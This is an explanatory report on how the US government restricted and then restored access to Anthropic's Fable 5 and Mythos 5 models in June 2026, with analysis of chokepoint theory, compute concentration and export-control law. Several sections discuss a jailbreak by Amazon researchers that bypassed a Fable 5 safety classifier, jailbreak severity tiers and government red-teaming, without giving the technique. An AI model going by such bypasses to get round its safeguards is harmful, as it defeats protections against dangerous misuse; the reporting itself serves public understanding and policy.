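# How a Frontier AI Provider's Home Government Controls Access to Its Models

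## Why does a closed model put its users under one government's authority?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers train it by using computers to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on very large amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

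The provider is the company that develops a model and offers access to it. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Users can then download the weights and run the model on machines of their choosing, and the provider cannot take the copies back. A closed model is one whose weights the provider keeps. Its users have only remote access, which means they send requests over the internet and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are all closed.

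### The chain of control

Each time someone uses a closed model, their software sends a request to a server, which checks the account, runs the model and returns the result. The provider can therefore refuse service at any time to one customer, one country or everybody. The government of the provider's home state, usually the state where the company has its headquarters, has legal authority over the provider and can order it to refuse. Users who are cut off cannot run the model themselves because they do not have its weights.

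Other governments have less power over the provider. They can forbid their residents to use a foreign model and close data centres on their own soil, but if the home state prohibits the service, they cannot make it lawful for the provider to resume it. Most countries are non-host countries, meaning that no frontier developer has its headquarters there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as governing models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

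The United States used this authority on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Some of those customers used Fable 5 through Bedrock, a product of Amazon's cloud division AWS, rather than through Anthropic's own service. AWS (2026) advertised that Bedrock kept customers' data within AWS, but they lost access too. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from a service that tracks outages, reproduces Amazon's notice, which said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon uses "region" to mean a group of data centres in one part of the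 world, so the revocation covered machines abroad as well as those in Virginia. The news site The State of AI reported that Microsoft's services also lost the models, and that no corporate contract offered a way round the order.

The legal duty fell on Anthropic, the model's supplier, and Amazon could offer only what Anthropic supplied, wherever the servers were. The provider's nationality is therefore a better guide to which government can end the service than the data centre's location.

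Amazon and Microsoft are also American companies, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if a European cloud company had held the weights on European machines. The result would probably have been the same, since the company would have run the model under a licence from Anthropic, and Anthropic would have had to withdraw it. But a European court or government would have had jurisdiction over the machines and the weights on them, a situation that nobody has tested.

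*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), which predates the order, distinguishes keeping data inside a country from having authority over the systems that process it. It argues that a law requiring local storage gives a government some oversight but leaves the country dependent on foreign cloud services, pre-trained models and APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests.

### Four powers

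A home state with authority over a provider can do more than cut off access to its models. It has at least four powers, which affect users in different ways.

- The power to cut off access. The government forbids the provider to serve some or all users, as in June 2026.
- The power to attach conditions to access. The provider may serve certain customers or permit certain uses, and must refuse the rest. On 26 June 2026 the Commerce Department freed a group of trusted partners, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the need for a licence to use Mythos 5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study from the University of Surrey. Other American institutions needed approval.
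- The power to learn first what a model can do. Government testers examine it before the public gets it. In the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute attack the model's safeguards in search of weaknesses. A foreign government can thus share in the knowledge, but it does so by the provider's agreement.
- The power to have the model changed. The government makes release depend on new safeguards or on the removal of some ability. Fable 5 came back to international users on 1 July 2026 with tighter guardrails.

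A provider can make this last kind of change without altering the model's weights. AWS describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 but without Fable 5's safety classifiers, which are additional programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. A provider can change what users receive by changing these classifiers, and it could do so for only some countries. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that different countries could receive different versions of the same American system, with the strongest abilities withheld from some of them.

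The government's requests for changes to a model carry weight because it can follow them with a prohibition. By the government's account, as Rozenshtein relates it, officials first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls when the company refused. The powers also differ in how visible they are. Users noticed when Fable 5 became unavailable, but a user abroad may never learn that a filter has become stricter or what the testers found.

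China also has authority over its own developers, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it could restrict Chinese firms' future models. Many of those firms have published their models' weights, and Beijing cannot recall the copies. Its power over foreign users of these models therefore lies mainly in deciding whether firms can publish the next generation's weights too.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

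Political scientists had a theory of this sort of power before anyone applied it to AI. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, start from the shape of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them, such as the channels through which they send payment instructions. In many global networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have a very large number of ties and the rest have few. Businesses create this pattern without any political purpose. Newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections, a service often becomes more valuable to each user as others join, and large operators have lower costs. The pattern is then hard to undo, because a rival must persuade many participants to move at the same time.

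A state with jurisdiction over the hubs can exploit them in two ways. It can deny others the use of a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to give the orders. The United States and its allies had what they needed for both effects in financial messaging, where most banks rely on a service named SWIFT. Farrell and Newman judge that the United States could gather information over the internet but had no institutions for demanding that other countries be shut out.

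The power to cut off access to a model matches the chokepoint effect, and Woodward and Rogoyski call the June order "a chokepoint being closed". Export control law made the order possible, although lawyers disagree about whether remote use of a model is an export.

Farrell and Newman's own distinctions weaken the comparison with finance. Their theory excludes goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. They also separate network power from an older, simpler kind, in which one country depends on another for a good it cannot get elsewhere. Control over a closed model is closer to this older kind. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it cannot leave on its own. A law firm that uses Claude gains little from other law firms using it, and can switch to a competitor without consulting them. Woodward and Rogoyski concede part of this when they write that the hub in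 AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

The strength of this power therefore depends on how good the substitutes are. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its older models and those of OpenAI and Google kept working. Customers lost the difference between the best model and the next best, and they had to switch, which was a real burden for businesses that had built Fable into their daily work and saw it stop mid-task. To close the chokepoint fully, Washington would have to bind every American provider at once, and Chinese models would still be available. However, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, which keeps the number of suppliers small even without any network effect.

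The panopticon effect fits the power to learn first only loosely. Farrell and Newman described a state that reads what other people send through the hub. Government testers who examine a model before release learn about the model but not about its users. Access to users' requests, which can contain company secrets or official papers, would be a closer parallel. Providers do hold such records. For Fable 5, Anthropic required that it keep customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. In April, before the June order, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that foreign governments feared both American access to their data and "kill switches" in American technology, though it allowed that the fears might be overblown (CNAS 2026).

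### How concentrated is the frontier?

A provider's home government matters to users abroad largely because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and they cite the Sovereign AI Index, a CNAS database. CNAS based that figure on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which it cites in a footnote to the index's introduction, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The index itself catalogues government-backed AI projects and excludes the United States and China, according to the method memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, which together make about 90 per cent. (GPUs are the chips that do most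 AI calculation, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.)

The figure shows where machines are located, so describing it as "control" goes beyond the data. A cluster in Abu Dhabi that serves an American company, for example, counts towards the United Arab Emirates. The figure also covers large GPU clusters in general, not just those used for frontier work. Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world cluster performance in March 2025, with uneven reporting, though it believed the overall distribution was broadly representative. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, China's share is too low. Epoch has since stopped maintaining the dataset.

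A different 90 per cent figure counts data centres by their operator's nationality. Allmind, summarising data from Oxford University, reports that American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that rent out computing for AI, with 87 American hubs and 39 Chinese ones. This measure comes closer to what "control" means, but it counts small and huge sites equally.

More recent evidence is indirect, because it doesn't measure countries' shares of computing power. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still relied on the May 2025 share, but added that America's largest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, compared with almost $1 trillion for data centres worldwide. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing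 power as Nvidia that year. Both figures make it unlikely that the American lead in computing has collapsed since 2025, and "roughly nine-tenths in two countries, most of it in one" remains a fair description if the proportions are treated as approximate.

For control over access, the nationality of the leading developers matters more than the location of the chips, because the government's order goes to the developer. Leading developers are also concentrated in fewer countries than chips are. CNAS finds that companies in the United States and China built virtually all of the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. In April, SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the American lead as having all but disappeared, but a harder test in July showed American models clearly ahead. British and American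 government evaluators had models try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer gets.

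The definition of a frontier developer is partly a convention. Schwab and colleagues count France and Canada as hosting none, although Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. They count a country only if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold borrowed from a Californian law. Outside estimates put Mistral and Cohere below it. Some national models are far below it. CNAS lists the South Korean model A.X K1 as having 33 billion weights active at a time and about 10 trillion units of training text. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per unit, training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

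The threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays fixed while the frontier advances, so a country can cross it without catching up. Epoch AI lists a planned campus in France, for Mistral's use, that would hold around 500,000 chips in 2028. At full theoretical speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a day. France is already a home state in the legal sense, since it has authority over Mistral and could, given a suitable law, order the company to turn away foreign customers. Canada could do the same with Cohere. Those customers could switch to stronger models, most of them American.

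## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by order on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic made Fable 5 for the general public. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable's safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user was notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests, but they intervened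 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme began in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 12 American technology and financial firms. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

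The growth of that list had already caused friction. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 additional organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company after the government asked it to. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

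### From launch to shutdown

The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice several times and officials did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

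The order followed a report by Amazon researchers describing a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

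Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

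Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, because the department uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, reproduces the central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before sending either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. It therefore covered access by a Canadian working in San Francisco and by Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

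The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American, because an internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship. It therefore switched off both models for everyone at about 10 p.m.

### The return of access

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington that weekend, but the first talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a reconstruction that relies heavily on an unnamed US official, describes what followed. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, told the company that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved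 them.

Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list held more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. A French engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5, but a French company could not. According to Nordqvist's *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), the administration did not say publicly how it had chosen the organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

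Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under full control. This order makes sense if the government was worried about misuse, because it can vet the users of a restricted product but has to rely on safeguards for one open to everyone.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, but Glasswing's foreign members had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other partners, domestic and international. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to serve them, but the government apparently still had some influence over which partners got access. On 3 July Axios reported that it was still uncertain when and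 how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

### How serious was the weakness?

Officials treated Amazon's finding as proof that users could access dangerous hacking abilities that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. In his first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave no facts to support this, and Anthropic complained the same day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

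Anthropic replied that the finding gave an attacker nothing new. It later tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of those flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, withholding Fable 5 did not deny China's military any capability described in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model could already do the same work.

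Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the dispute, because the order had closed its best product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some outsiders agreed with it, however. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Their view is especially significant because they were on the government's side, though they are unnamed.

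Anthropic's tests do not fully address the government's concern, though. They show that the outputs in one report were harmless, or at least that an attacker could get them elsewhere. The government also had to consider what else a user might get with the same method or a similar one. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, only the safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release.

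Anthropic ranks bypasses, known in the industry as jailbreaks, by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its launch announcement three weeks earlier said that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests.

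A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the public accounts do not include the results. The reported outputs look unremarkable, but without the test results, outsiders cannot judge how likely it is that a more serious bypass was possible.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic had to change Fable 5 before it got the model back, so it trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Both can be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but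 still wanted this particular gap closed.

The company also made promises about its conduct. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick recorded a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from the letter of 30 June:

- to look for security risks and address them without waiting for others to report them;
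- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer set of commitments that day, for the period after the models' return:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help.
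- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and send its reports on attackers to the government before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first measure.

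Much of this was not new, because Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The main change was in what could happen if Anthropic stopped. Frenkel and Swanson reported for the New York Times that Lutnick reserved the right to revisit his decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic describes its side as cooperation, but the government has shown that it is willing to shut down the company's best products. The order covered only two models, but the commitments also extend to models that did not yet exist.

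### Why did the government do it?

The order has three main explanations. The government may have used an unsuitable law to respond to a real security worry, wanted to put pressure on one company, or deliberately acted against foreign users. Many officials took part, so it may have had more than one motive.

The French-based legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode*, written while the order was in force, that a security worry lay behind it. He notes that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, which would have cut off Americans as well. He argues that the government then used export control, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, because no law gave it a clear and quick way to order a domestic shutdown. Evidence that came out later supports him. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned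 Lutnick after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios.

Christakis allows that officials may have misjudged the danger, or even acted out of hostility to the company. He also calls nationality a strange filter for dangerous use, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 without breaching the order, but a French expert protecting a hospital could not. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives some basis for fearing foreign military use, but says there is no precedent for using this fear to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

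Officials' differing reasons for the restrictions also complicate the security explanation. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Press reports also said that someone in China was suspected of having gained access to Mythos. The evidence was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A better classifier would address concerns about a bypass, but it would not strengthen government computers or remove a suspect customer. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he credited the steps Anthropic had taken, which suggests that the safeguards and the company's cooperation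 mattered most by then.

Those who see political pressure can point to months of hostility towards Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of scaring people to get regulation that suited it, and the Pentagon later blacklisted it in a dispute over military uses of its models. Only Anthropic received a letter in June, although the experts who wrote to the administration said other leading models had the same weakness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer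 of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the order an escalation in the politicisation of AI.

But the alarm came from Amazon, which had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. An administration official also said Anthropic was treated differently because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The government's later treatment of OpenAI fits this explanation. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at the government's request. Anthropic had refused a request before it received its order, so the refusal explains the harsher treatment at least as well as the old feud does. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico export controls were "a last resort". Officials may still have run out of patience sooner with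 a company they already distrusted.

The least supported explanation for what happened on 12 June is that the United States deliberately moved against foreign users, a view several European politicians adopted. Americans lost both models along with everyone else, and Lutnick apparently wanted that. The order also damaged the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme evidently no longer mattered to those making the decisions. His complaint suggests indifference towards foreign customers more than a plan to shut them out.

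Christakis relied on the fact that the measure did not spare Americans, but his article does not address the letter of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only. Foreign companies that had used Mythos to protect their systems were still waiting when the controls ended. Whatever officials intended at the start, they gave Americans priority when deciding who would get the more powerful model back. Fable 5, by contrast, returned everywhere at once.

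Reports conflict about the NSA's role, which could change this account. The Washington Post reported that the agency was seeking export controls before Fable 5 was public, while the New York Times, as Christakis notes, reported that it was not involved in the decision itself. If the Post is right, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to impose export controls that part of the government already wanted because of concern about who was using Mythos. That would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was already available to vetted users without the cybersecurity safeguards. A simpler explanation is that officials named both products because they share one model. Choosing between these explanations would require the government's internal records from before 11 June, which are not public.

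## Does US law allow the government to decide who may use a model?

US law lets the government control which foreigners receive a model's weights. It is doubtful whether the government can also control who uses a model over the internet, and no known court ruling has settled the question. The order of 12 June 2026 depended on that second power, because nearly everyone who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could reach them only over the internet.

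### How export control works

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad authority over exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Unlike earlier export statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act by writing the Export Administration Regulations and issuing licences.

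The Act covers commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a jet engine is a commodity and the instructions for making it are technology. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number that helps determine which destinations require a licence. Most goods are not on the list and can go to most countries without a licence.

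The Act, part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), gives "export" two meanings. The first is sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including as a file. The second, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas would need a licence to send a document to China, she may therefore also need one to show it to a Chinese colleague in Texas.

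American citizens, lawful permanent residents and some refugees do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic announced that the June order covered "any foreign national", but Lutnick referred to foreign persons, a term that excludes a French engineer with a green card.

New export rules usually take months to write, but an is-informed letter, which the Act also allows, takes effect at once, even for items that are on no list. A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction per violation. If each answer to a foreign user counted as a violation, a provider that ignored a letter could owe an enormous sum within hours. Providers therefore have good reason to comply even with a letter they believe to be unlawful.

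### From chips to weights to access

The government's controls on AI began with hardware. In August 2022, BIS sent is-informed letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about their leading AI chips, and in October it published general rules on advanced chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions. Export law suits chips well because they are physical objects that must cross a border to reach a foreign owner.

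In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended control to weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.) Sending such weights abroad required a licence unless an exception applied. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, mainly in order to ration chips:

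- Eighteen close allies could import chips fairly freely, and companies based there could also receive weights.
- Most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in effect shut out.

The control on weights did not affect remote use of Claude or GPT in any tier.

Accounts of the rule's present status differ. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. According to Just Security, Commerce only announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown, writing on 30 June 2026, describes a policy of non-enforcement. These accounts are mostly compatible if the department stopped enforcing the rule without formally repealing it. On every account, 4E091 has no practical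 effect, and Lutnick did not rely on it. The difference could matter to a later government, which might revive an unenforced rule with an announcement but would have to reissue a repealed one.

With the June order, the department moved from controlling a model's weights to controlling the running model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law, though the letter itself used familiar terms. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries or within one, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. On a narrow reading, these terms apply only when somebody receives the model itself, so Anthropic could have kept answering foreign users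 from American servers.

The department meant more than that. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June, quoted by Albergotti and Smith, that safeguards were now good enough for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. He then gave them access by removing the licence requirement for exporting the model to them, treating access and export as the same thing.

### The two grounds in the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so commentators who wrote earlier had to guess at its legal basis. Lutnick based the letter on section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which concerns emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

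Section 4817 requires the president to run an interagency process to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary may then control those technologies. Congress expressly allowed interim controls and gave an is-informed letter as an example, so the form Lutnick used was permitted. A Reuters report in Dawn cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

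The difficulty is that the department must first identify the technology to be controlled. That process has to consider how far the technology has developed abroad and how controls would affect its development at home, and it has to include a period for public comment, but Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. The department could reply that it only needs to identify a broad field. In November 2018 it did invite comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but inviting comments on candidates is different from choosing one.

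On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Mayer Brown also points out that technology has to be information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed in this way. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

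The military-intelligence ground does not require this process. Under section 744.22(b) of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau can require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The item does not have to be on the control list.

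Lutnick used this provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

A reasonable argument for wide scope is that the provision covers diversion, in which an item goes first to a harmless buyer and then to a forbidden one. Diversion is easier with an online service than with a machine, because a Russian officer can open an account under a French name and hide his location. A licence requirement for Russia alone would do little to stop him. But the same reasoning would apply to any online service that an intelligence agency might want, leaving the words "specific exports" with almost no meaning. The argument is weaker still for Anthropic's own staff, because the company knows who they are.

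Using section 744.22 as the legal ground was also harsh on innocent users, because BIS reviews licence applications under that section with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a buyer linked to Russian military intelligence, but the June letter applied the same provision to a Canadian bank.

The order needed only one valid ground, but both of its grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If answering a remote request is none of these, neither ground covers ordinary users.

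### Is answering a request an export?

BIS addressed similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In the first, BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power. According to DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarised the opinions, BIS concluded that the service is not itself subject to the regulations, provided that the company does not export controlled software or technology. If a customer uses the rented machines to send something abroad, the customer is the exporter.

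In its 2011 opinion, BIS found that a cloud company needed no deemed-export licence for the foreign technicians who maintain its systems. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes, BIS did not address cases where the company itself releases controlled technology to other foreigners.

The third opinion is the closest to the case of a closed model. A company had asked BIS about customers who used its software in the cloud without downloading it. According to DeButts, BIS (2014) concluded that giving customers this access did not export the software to them. Someone who uses Fable 5 is in much the same position, because they receive the model's output but not the model itself.

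These opinions answer particular questions and do not have the force of a statute, so BIS can change its position. But it kept to this view for 17 years, companies built their businesses on it, and all three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

Members of Congress understood the law the same way. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access of items". His main concern was Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, a practice the department restricted in November 2026 through licences for the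 chips themselves.

Courts are wary of using an unfinished bill to interpret an older law, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that existing laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, the bill is hard to reconcile with the position that Commerce already had the power.

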